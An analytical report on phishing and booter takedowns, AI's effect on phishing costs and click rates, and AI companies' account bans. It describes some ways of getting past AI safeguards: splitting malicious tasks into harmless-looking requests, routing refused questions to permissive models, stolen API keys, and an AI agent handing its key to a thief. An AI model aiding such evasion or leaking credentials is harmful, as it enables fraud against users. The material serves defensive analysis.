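The Outsider phishing kit specialized in text messages and had 267 templates imitating banks, postal services, toll systems and others. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June operation in which the FBI, Google and the telecommunications company Lumen took thousands of Outsider's domains, as well as its main servers, its online shop and about $100,000 from its payment wallets.

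The security company Group-IB had linked more than 10,000 domains to Outsider before the operation and found over 700 new ones afterwards. These totals cover periods of different lengths, so the 93% difference between them doesn't measure the fall in the monthly rate. If the 10,000 domains accumulated from December to May, when Group-IB was tracking the kit's pages, the earlier rate was about 1,700 a month. Mascellino's article doesn't make clear whether the new domains appeared within one month or over the period up to September. The monthly rate would have fallen by about 58% in the first case and 84% in the second. Either drop would be substantial, but customers could still use the kit after losing the central servers.

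In September, Microsoft got court permission to shut down EvilTokens, one of the services that sold device-code phishing. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. Any former Tycoon customers who had moved to EvilTokens had about six months to use it before they had to move again.

In October, Microsoft, Japanese police and the healthcare security organisation Health-ISAC obtained a court order against the infrastructure of three connected services, CoGUI, Iron Man and YAM Store (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*). CoGUI and Iron Man supplied phishing templates. YAM Store sold stolen or fraudulently created Microsoft and Google accounts, which phishers could use as infrastructure. The three had enabled more than 750 million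 messages to Microsoft customers since January. That is about 80 million a month, around five times Tycoon's average in late 2025.

Acting against all three services should make displacement harder. CoGUI's users had begun moving to Iron Man by midyear, so closing CoGUI alone would have left them an obvious alternative. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes the services as parts of an interconnected Chinese-language criminal network. Microsoft also disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to YAM Store, which removed supplies that phishers could have used with another kit.

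It is too early to judge the September and October operations. The Tycoon seizure would have looked like a success if measured after two days, but a failure after two weeks.

### Evidence from DDoS-for-hire services

The best-designed studies of what happens when police close criminal services are about booters rather than phishing services. Booters sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. They charge about $10 to $20 a month, and their customers are often young people who want to disrupt an online game.

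Researchers can count many of the attacks without relying on data from booters or police. Booters often attack by sending small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run honeypots that imitate these servers and record each victim's address.

For *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues modelled the weekly number of these attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. Attacks had been growing by about 1% a week and varied with the school year, so a simple comparison of before and after could mislead. Their model has the form:

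log(expected attacks) = base level + trend × week + seasonal effect + intervention effect

After an FBI operation in December 2018, there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected. This estimate comes from a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than independent random events would. The operation's coefficient was −0.393, which multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68.

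| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, taking 7 booters offline (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

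Closing one large booter reduced attacks briefly, while closing many at once, or closing the forum where people found them, reduced attacks for longer. Even the longer reductions are modest over a full year. A 32% fall for 10 weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks, and a 30% fall for 13 weeks prevents 7.5%.

After an operation led by the Dutch police closed Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, probably in revenge against the police.

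Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below their model's prediction, then matched those periods to known events. Their statistics understate the likelihood of a chance match, because their list had more than a dozen events in under three years and an unrelated dip had a fair chance of falling near one of them. Differences between countries give some support to a causal explanation. After the FBI operation, attacks on American addresses fell by 49%, while attacks on addresses in France, which has its own large French-language booter market, hardly changed.

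The study's clearest comparison concerns an advertising campaign rather than a seizure. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British addresses stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American addresses continued to rise. The advertisements worked on new customers who thought booters were more or less legal, but few people who rent phishing kits are likely to think the same of them.

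### Why a second wave of seizures did less

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*. American, British and Dutch authorities seized booters in December 2022 and again in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them about the law.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
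| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The booters that returned received 80–90% fewer total visits on their new domains than they had on the seized ones, even though most of the new names closely resembled the old. But the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both waves, and new small ones appeared. Tracking only the seized services would have made the takedowns look far more effective than they were, which is a reason for caution about Tycoon's 99.8% decline.

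Vu and colleagues summarize the first wave as a fall of 20–40% in attacks. They fitted a similar model to four sources of data, and converting its coefficients to percentages gives a wider range:

| Data | December 2022 | May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | +27%* | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | −33%* | +24%* |
| Netscout, a network-security company (UDP attacks) | −16% | +3%* | −18% |
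| Booters' own counts | −13% | 0%* | −9%* |

(An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant. UDP is the type of internet traffic that the forged-sender method uses.)

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when police seized nothing, as they did after the first wave of seizures. The model adjusts for the season, but the two years of data include only two Christmases from which to estimate its effect. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures. If the first wave cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, it would have prevented about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

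The second wave had no clear effect, though the honeypot data are too noisy to rule one out. AmpPot's estimate is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. Netscout's data and the booters' own counts are more precise and make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely.

Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave drove out the less committed operators. Those who remained had also learned from experience. Nine booters lost their domains in both waves, and the second time they were running again a median of only one hour after registering a new one. Some had moved away from American registrars, whose share of the seized domains fell from 88% to 69%.

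But the second wave was also less than a quarter of the size of the first and didn't coincide with Christmas, so its weak result doesn't prove that repeated seizures stop working. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that police could keep attacks 30% lower all year by repeating the operation every six weeks.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that short disruptions are still worthwhile, especially during school holidays, because they waste operators' time and make customers less sure that a service is safe to use. However, some users have alternatives ready. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also visited at least one other.

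### What arrests add

An operator can start again after a seizure, though an arrest may prevent that. After the FBI's 2018 operation, attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. CrowdStrike makes the same argument about Tycoon's recovery. When it reported the recovery, it knew of no action against the people running Tycoon.

The booter studies don't show that arrests make the effect of a seizure last longer. Police arrested Webstresser's alleged administrators in four countries, but attacks recovered after three weeks. The first wave of seizures in 2022 came with seven arrests, and its effect lasted at most six weeks. Collier and colleagues consider it an open question whether a takedown needs arrests to work. Competitors can take over an arrested operator's customers, as they can after a seizure. In 2018, one surviving booter ended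 up with about 60% of the market.

Prison sentences are no more reliable as a deterrent. Attacks fell after two of the court cases in the model, but Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect across all of them. Other events may also have contributed to the large drop after the Mirai sentencing. Enforcement may discourage some operators over a longer period. After the first wave in 2022, 23 of the 48 seized booters never returned. Vu and colleagues found two operators who openly gave up, selling their domains and code or looking for freelance programming work. Forum users were also more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Police combined seizures, arrests, warnings and fake sites, so the study can't show which of these changed people's minds.

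Police can also go after a service's customers, who could otherwise move to a competitor. British police used a leaked database from the booter LizardStresser to arrest six buyers and visit about 50 other registered users. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users. Collier and colleagues attribute 13 weeks of reduced attacks, the longest effect in their study, to the closure of HackForums' booter section. The operation took place during those weeks, so the arrests may account for part of the reduction.

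So far, phishing allows only a rough comparison of shutdowns with and without arrests. Tycoon's email volume fell to almost nothing with no reported arrests, so a service can decline without them. In the EvilTokens case, authorities seized the websites and arrested two alleged operators. If the service stays closed, the arrests may be one reason, but one case isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the seizure.

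## What AI changes in the economics of phishing

A phisher who loses a site or a service has to pay to start again, and AI could lower that price. AI could also lead more people to respond to each lure, or help criminals take more from each victim. Several experiments have tested how people respond, but for most of the other effects, the evidence is limited to descriptions of criminals' software.

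### Who clicks on AI-written emails

Most of the experiments involve spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran an early trial with 101 people recruited around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails, not phishing. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of about 25:

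| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

AI seemed to match the experts, but the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote a separate message. The groups were also so small that a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 73%. The security company Kaseya nevertheless gives these figures, 54% and 12%, as the click rates for AI-generated and standard phishing in general, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results in a journal, so it isn't new evidence.

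A much larger trial gives lower numbers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training:

| Email | Delivered | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by hand | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
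| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the second row because it divides by emails sent. The other rows use emails delivered.)

AI made no clear difference to the click rates of generic emails. Personalization raised click rates, by a factor of 2.74 according to Czybik and colleagues. But the personalized emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. In six groups of people with public information, generic emails got click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and the amount of information. The average across these groups is 5.9%, which suggests that personalization raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8. This estimate is also rough, because each group had only about 100 people.

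The emails also differed in subject. The generic ones concerned a password reset or a staff survey, while many of the personalized ones proposed conferences or collaborations. Subject alone can have a large effect. In an experiment with 7,225 students, the version that threatened their course registration got clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions (*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026)).

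More information about a target didn't make the AI's emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of them, about half the rate of everyone else. The software tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that would have made the message convincing. But Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, and they had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise. A phisher with a stronger model and unsuspecting targets would probably do better.

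Other trials add less evidence. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom (11%) clicked. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made a difference. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside an organisation with about 9,000 employees, and found that AI-written versions worked about as well as human-written ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate messages, which doesn't show how many would have clicked.

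If clicks turn into losses at a constant rate, a 1.8-fold increase in clicks would cancel most of the benefit of a large improvement in takedown. In the invented example from the start, phishing cost $15 million a month. Personalizing every lure would raise that to $27 million, and faster takedown that halved the victims per attack would then reduce it only to $13.5 million.

### What a personalized lure costs

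Phishers could already send the same generic lure to a million people at little cost. AI mainly saves time and money on researching individuals and writing to them. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target by hand and under 3 minutes when a person corrected the AI's work. The fully automated version cost about 4 cents per email. In the German trial, an experienced researcher was given seven minutes for each email, while the AI system took 45 seconds and cost less than 3 cents.

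The handmade emails worked better than the AI-personalized ones, but they cost far more per click. At a 24.2% click rate, each click took 29 minutes of work, or about $4.80 at a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour. A click on an AI-personalized email cost about 29 cents.

If 8% of the people who click become victims, roughly the rate in the earlier traffic and honeypot data, the AI-written lures cost about $3.60 per victim. A site that catches 18 victims would need around 2,200 emails costing $65, several times the price of a typical phishing domain. For a phisher who personalizes, the unopened lures wasted by a takedown may therefore cost more than the lost domain. At $50 per victim, though, the site would still bring in $900.

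AI also makes it easier for phishers to work in other languages. *EvilTokens* (Devendorf, 2026), an analysis for the security company Abnormal, found that the EvilTokens phishing service translates emails automatically with OpenAI's software. The analysis doesn't measure how many more victims this brings in.

### Building the next site

Phishers could already replace pages quickly without AI. Trend Micro counted more than 24,000 domains used by the phishing service Tycoon 2FA and its roughly 2,000 customers since 2023. If the count runs to the seizure in March 2026, that averages about 25 new domains a day. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) lists "dynamic decoy pages" among the service's defences against scanners, but software can vary a page from a template without AI.

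The same is true of newer services. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* describes a control panel closely linked to EvilTokens that lets customers put phishing pages directly on Cloudflare's servers. It uses Cloudflare's standard developer interface, which needs no AI. If replacing a page takes minutes, AI can't save much time.

AI could matter more for the software behind a whole service. Atos' *From Prompt to Phish* examines a connected group of phishing platforms and concludes from their source code that the developers probably relied heavily on AI. Atos doesn't say how long the work would have taken without it. If operators can rewrite their software in days, police will gain less time by seizing a service. But a service also has to find hosting and win back its customers. Tycoon almost disappeared within months of its seizure even though AI coding tools were widely available, so access to those tools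 evidently wasn't enough to save it.

### Finding the valuable mailboxes

Criminals who break into a work mailbox often use it for business email compromise, in which they send a company payment instructions that seem to come from a colleague or supplier. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in reported losses from this fraud in 2025. The criminal first has to find out who handles payments and which invoices are due. This used to require reading a lot of email.

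EvilTokens does much of this reading with AI. According to Devendorf, it uses Meta's LLaMA model to extract account numbers, transfer amounts and payment deadlines. Cisco Talos, citing research by the security company Sekoia, reports that the service also scores each mailbox for financial exposure and drafts three possible frauds. Devendorf writes that getting usable information after a break-in now takes seconds instead of hours, but gives no measurements. Microsoft observed that the attackers picked out people in financial, executive or administrative roles from a large pool of compromised accounts.

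This should raise the average loss per victim and could also reduce the time available to protect an account. Under the exponential model used earlier, if the average delay between visit and fraud fell from about five days to one, securing accounts within a day would prevent only 37% of the fraud instead of 82%. EvilTokens renews its access to each account twice a day and can keep that access for up to 90 days unless someone revokes it.

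### How much more phishing there is

One person can produce more with AI. The German trial's software wrote 4,010 personalized emails in about 50 hours. At seven minutes each, a person would need 468 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks, to write them. The best-documented example of a whole attack comes from outside phishing. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using 1,088 prompts to get AI to execute 5,317 commands.

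Growth figures from security companies are harder to interpret. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports a 1,380% rise in device-code phishing between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) attributes the whole rise to EvilTokens and says AI was the main reason. But Huntress counted all the device-code phishing it saw, including attacks through other services, and its figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

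At least part of the growth is due instead to EvilTokens generating the device code when the victim clicks. A device code expires after 15 minutes, so older attacks that put the code in the email failed if the victim opened the email too late. Microsoft considers generating the code on click pivotal to the campaign's success, and a simple script can do it.

It isn't certain how much of the lure text AI writes. Huntress found no two identical lures across 344 victim organisations and takes this as a sign of AI. Microsoft also says the attackers used AI to match emails to each victim's job. But Devendorf says EvilTokens uses AI to read stolen mail, not to write phishing emails. These accounts could all be right if EvilTokens customers write their lures with other AI tools. Unique text is weak evidence of AI in any case, since Cisco Talos found two nearly identical lures whose differences included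 short random strings.

The security-training company Hoxhunt estimates AI use in phishing from clues in the emails, such as comments left in the code, emojis and overly formal language. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that the estimate was below 5% for most of 2025, and SC Media reports that it was 40% in January 2026. People can produce the same clues, and careful phishers can remove them. Even an accurate estimate of how many phishers use AI would not show how many more victims they reach with it.

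Total attack counts show no comparable jump. APWG recorded 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025 (quoted in *Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) and about 7% more in the second quarter of 2026. The Cybercrime Information Center's count rose much faster, but so did the number of reports it received. Neither count would reveal a shift to fewer, more profitable attacks.

Official loss figures have only just begun to identify AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives these totals for complaints to the FBI:

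| | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves $261 million for every other kind of fraud, including phishing. The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low, and a victim often can't tell whether AI wrote an email. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it.

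### When pages and addresses are disposable

If phishers can replace a page at once, faster takedown reduces harm only when something else limits them. Because of AI, writing text no longer limits them much. Sending emails still does, because mail providers can block unfamiliar senders. EvilTokens gets around this by sending from hijacked accounts, whose messages pass the standard checks on a sender's identity. Each successful attack can supply an account for the next one, so securing hijacked mailboxes quickly may prevent more harm than removing pages. Phishers also still need somewhere to receive the money, and none of the measurements above show that AI has made money mules or their bank accounts easier to get.

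Similarly, adding an address to a blocklist after a victim visits it protects nobody if each victim gets a different address. The rock-phish gang was already varying its addresses in 2007, but defenders could still act against the domains those addresses shared. Phishing in 2025 had a similar weakness. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204% as firms face a malicious email* reports data from the security company Cofense in which 76% of the initial links were unique but 94% shared IP addresses.

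Blocking a shared server isn't always practical. Microsoft found that the EvilTokens campaign relied heavily on large cloud services, such as Cloudflare and Amazon's, that also host legitimate sites. So it looks for patterns across a campaign, including the sender's behavior and the messages' content. Companies can also switch off device-code login for employees who don't need it, which stops device-code phishing against them however many addresses the phisher has.

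### What defenders gain

AI can recognize many phishing emails that people miss. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and it identified 97.25% of them. It raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make a mail filter unusable.

Existing filters could be much better. Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on 3,949 of their emails, and it flagged only one. They note that the filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names. AI filters can also fail badly when poorly configured. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found failure rates above 97% under instructions deliberately chosen to weaken them.

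AI can also find phishing sites early. In the test by Kaur and colleagues, Chrome had no warning yet for more than half of the login-stealing sites their AI system found.

AI could also write takedown requests in the format and language each host prefers, work that takedown companies already partly automate. But someone at the host or registrar still has to act on the request, and many sites stayed up for more than a day after Kaur and colleagues reported them.

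## What banning AI accounts achieves

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off an abuser without having to persuade a host or registrar to act, a step that slows many phishing takedowns. But the abuser can open another account, steal a customer's access or switch to a different model. AI companies describe many bans in their reports but seldom say what the abusers did next.

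### From detection to ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how the company handles misuse of its Claude models. Programs called classifiers block some requests and flag others. Other software looks for accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell Claude to people in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Investigators work out what the user was doing and who else was involved. Some cases start with a tip, such as one from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group. Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its detection, and passes details to other AI companies and the authorities where it thinks this is useful. Google also closes accounts, and it uses classifiers and protections built into its Gemini models.

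Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This takes longer, but banning one account leaves the organisation's others working. Police make a similar choice when they spend months preparing to seize a whole phishing service.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had used API keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and filed the suit against ten people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered the service and resold access, with instructions for making content such as sexual images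 of celebrities.

Microsoft sued five months after discovering the misuse, but it could cancel stolen keys in the meantime, so the gap doesn't show how long the misuse lasted. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group. The Record reports that some members then turned on one another, and that people in the group's channels posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawsuit unsettled the group, but these reactions don't show whether the group produced fewer images. Microsoft's amended complaint also links one defendant to software that used what appear to be stolen Google keys, so losing access to Microsoft's service might not have stopped him.

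### What abusers had done before the ban

To judge whether a faster ban would have helped, outsiders need to know when the misuse began, when the ban came and how much harm the abuser did in between. Anthropic gives only part of this for three cases that involve fraud or phishing:

| Case | Time from first misuse to ban | What the abusers had done | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese studio with over 20 fake dating apps | Not given (the figures cover two weeks in April 2026) | Used more than 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people | Not given |
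| Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group | Not given (they used one stolen key for about three weeks) | Stolen data from several companies and worked on a shop for stolen card details | Not given |
| An Iranian developer of phishing pages and spyware | Not given | Built fake login pages and a program that records keystrokes | Not given |

OpenAI's reports also describe bans on fraudsters. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a fake dating agency, apparently run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual prompts and an automated chatbot. Another OpenAI report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two propaganda campaigns. It doesn't say when the operators of either campaign began using ChatGPT, when OpenAI banned their accounts, or what they did afterwards.

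A few of Anthropic's other cases allow a rough estimate of how quickly it banned accounts. A Russian team began writing software for attack drones in mid-May 2026. Since the report covers action up to August, the ban came within about three and a half months. In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with risky virus research in May 2026, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved that month. But the platform behind the request already served dozens of researchers, so it had probably begun using Claude earlier.

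Some attacks take hours rather than weeks. The extortionists went from first access to bulk theft at one software company in hours, and used a single stolen token to take full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have been too late for both companies, though it could have protected later victims.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't a reliable guide to how long a typical abuser lasts. It has also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Anthropic says these are a subset of all its bans, chosen because it had enough detail on each. A count of bans, like a count of takedowns, is hard to interpret because it can rise when detection improves or when the same people keep coming back.

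### What a ban can't undo

The effect of a ban depends on how the abuser uses the model. The dating personas needed Claude for every reply, so a ban could stop their messages at once, just as a takedown stops a phishing site from collecting passwords. They sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 7,000 an hour. If the studio had no other access to a model, banning it an hour sooner would have prevented thousands of deceptive messages.

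Other abusers need the model only while they build something. The Iranian developer's fake login pages don't use Claude when a victim enters a password. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on the service's own machines with local AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the consultant's development work but not the platform. In such cases a ban prevents most harm if it comes before the product works.

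AI companies can see an attack while someone is still preparing it, whereas phishing defenders usually find a site after the first victims have arrived. Anthropic says it broke up some propaganda operations before they could build an audience, including a French advertising firm's network of about 70 fake news sites. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response. That may be because of the ban, or because the articles didn't interest readers.

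Even so, the company sees only part of the operation. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed the deception or the payments. The Iranian developer split the work into harmless-looking requests for web pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread tasks over smaller sessions. The company also has no direct way to count the victims once the text or code leaves its servers.

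### Abusers who come back

In the virus-research case, the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of the ban and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

According to Anthropic, people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train Alibaba's own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

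OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work.

These examples don't show how often banned abusers come back. A company learns that someone has returned only if it recognizes them, and it has nothing to report when an abuser gives up.

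For an abuser with a pool of accounts, the replacement time is close to zero. A phisher who loses a site may also lose the victims who would have followed links to it. The dating studio kept its apps and users on its own systems, so a new Claude account could have taken over the existing conversations. In that situation, faster bans mainly raise the abuser's costs:

account cost per person = price of an account ÷ (people served per day × days before the ban)

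Suppose an account costs $1. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account handled about 860 exchanges a day, and the dating personas sent each person an average of 94 messages. If each message takes one exchange, an account can handle conversations with about nine people a day.

| Time before the ban | Account cost per person |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 cent |
| 1 day | 11 cents |
| 1 hour | $2.60 |

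This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines figures from two unrelated operations and leaves out usage fees. Banning accounts after one day instead of ten would add 10 cents to the cost of deceiving each person, too little to make most frauds unprofitable. A ban within an hour might make a low-value fraud unprofitable. In the formula, a tenfold rise in the price of an account has the same effect as banning it ten times sooner.

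### How the market for Twitter accounts recovered

Good evidence on account prices comes from an earlier form of abuse. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, over about ten months from June 2012. The median price was 4 cents. The sellers registered accounts automatically, often through what appeared to be hacked computers around the world, and kept them for a median of 31 days before selling them. Twitter looked mainly for accounts that were already sending spam, and eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that the researchers left unused.

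The researchers then used patterns in the accounts' names and sign-up behaviour to identify several million more. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those they hadn't sold yet. One seller wrote that "all of the stock got suspended", and a large online shop temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. The researchers kept ordering:

| | Right after the suspensions | Two weeks later |
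|---|---|---|
| Accounts bought | 14,067 | 6,879 |
| Already suspended on arrival | 90% | 54% |
| Cost per working account, at 4 cents each | 40 cents | 9 cents |

Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices or delay in deliveries. But as the last row shows, the cost of a working account rose about tenfold before falling to roughly double its original level. Because sellers offered to replace faulty accounts within 48 hours, they may have borne this increase for some buyers.

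The suspensions were also accurate. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests to be fraudulent. These figures probably miss some legitimate users who didn't appeal, but they suggest that a company can ban accounts on a large scale without locking out many innocent people.

The study measured the supply of accounts, not the amount of spam, so it can't show how much harm the suspensions prevented. In a typical month, the 27 sellers had registered only 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam, so spammers had plenty of other sources. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require Twitter to detect fraudulent accounts at sign-up and make them more expensive to create.

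### What phone checks did to the price

Some sign-up checks raise the price of an account more than others. Twitter accounts cost an average of $47 per thousand with a confirmed email address and $30 without one. Sellers advertised Facebook accounts for about $0.10 each, or $0.45 to $1.50 each if verified by phone. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't confirm that the Facebook offers were genuine.

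In a later study, over ten months, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and also studied a random sample of 300,000 (*Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*). Phone verification made accounts 10 to 100 times more expensive, according to their slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. CAPTCHA and email checks together added only about half a cent to the cost of an account, because people would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs for 70 cents and 1,000 email accounts from the Russian provider Mail.ru cost $5.

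Sellers avoided much of the expense of phone checks by using free internet phone services instead of real numbers. By the earlier formula, a hundredfold rise in price would be as effective as banning accounts a hundred times sooner, but a company can't count on that rise if sellers can find free numbers.

### Stolen keys

A thief who steals an API key doesn't need to pass any sign-up checks. In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A researcher had put an AI-written app on a rented server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check (METR, 2026). The thief asked an AI agent on the server for its key and used it for three weeks. The usage would normally have cost about $600,000, or roughly $1,200 an hour, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

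METR was used to heavy traffic and spurious error messages, so the extra usage didn't stand out. The key had no spending limit, and METR received no bill that might have revealed the theft. METR eventually noticed the increase and alerted the developer. METR doesn't say what the thief used the model for, so the $600,000 measures the value of the stolen service, not the harm to others.

The stolen key in the extortion case also lasted about three weeks. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political organisations. The hacktivist's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. These three cases show that quick action after detection can achieve little if detection takes weeks, though they aren't a representative sample of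 thefts.

A stolen key poses much the same problem as a phishing page on a hacked website. Closing the whole account would punish the innocent customer, so it is better for the provider to cancel only the key. This won't be enough if the thief can still get into the customer's systems. Anthropic found malware that kept collecting new login sessions after victims had reset the old ones. Phishers can similarly return to a hacked site if its security hole is still open.

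Criminals have many stolen AI keys to choose from. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found such keys powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Customers of criminal AI tools may not know which company's model they are using. Sellers advertised Xanthorox as a private AI for malware and phishing, but it ran on commercial and open-source tools, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. Google disabled accounts linked to this kind of abuse.

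One thief broke into an AI vendor's test system and took keys for several providers. If only one provider had cancelled its key, the other keys would still have worked. AI companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. Anthropic did so in the dating case, where other companies' models edited profile pictures and suggested replies for the human workers. Clayton and Moore estimated how much such sharing would speed up phishing takedown, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for AI companies.

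### How to measure the effect of faster bans

AI companies could start by publishing three dates for each operation (the first misuse, the first alert and the ban), along with the amount of misuse in each interval. The share of misuse that came after the first alert is the most that quicker action could have prevented. In the study of one financial company's customers, the equivalent share was about 38% of phishing victims. Companies that keep request logs could calculate this share for many past cases.

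Measuring a ban's effect would also require following abusers afterward, including to other companies' models. Fake dating apps would be a good test because they take payments. Apple's and Google's records could show whether an app's income fell after a ban, even if the app had switched to another model to write its messages. Those records would omit payments made through outside processors, so the processors would have to contribute data too.

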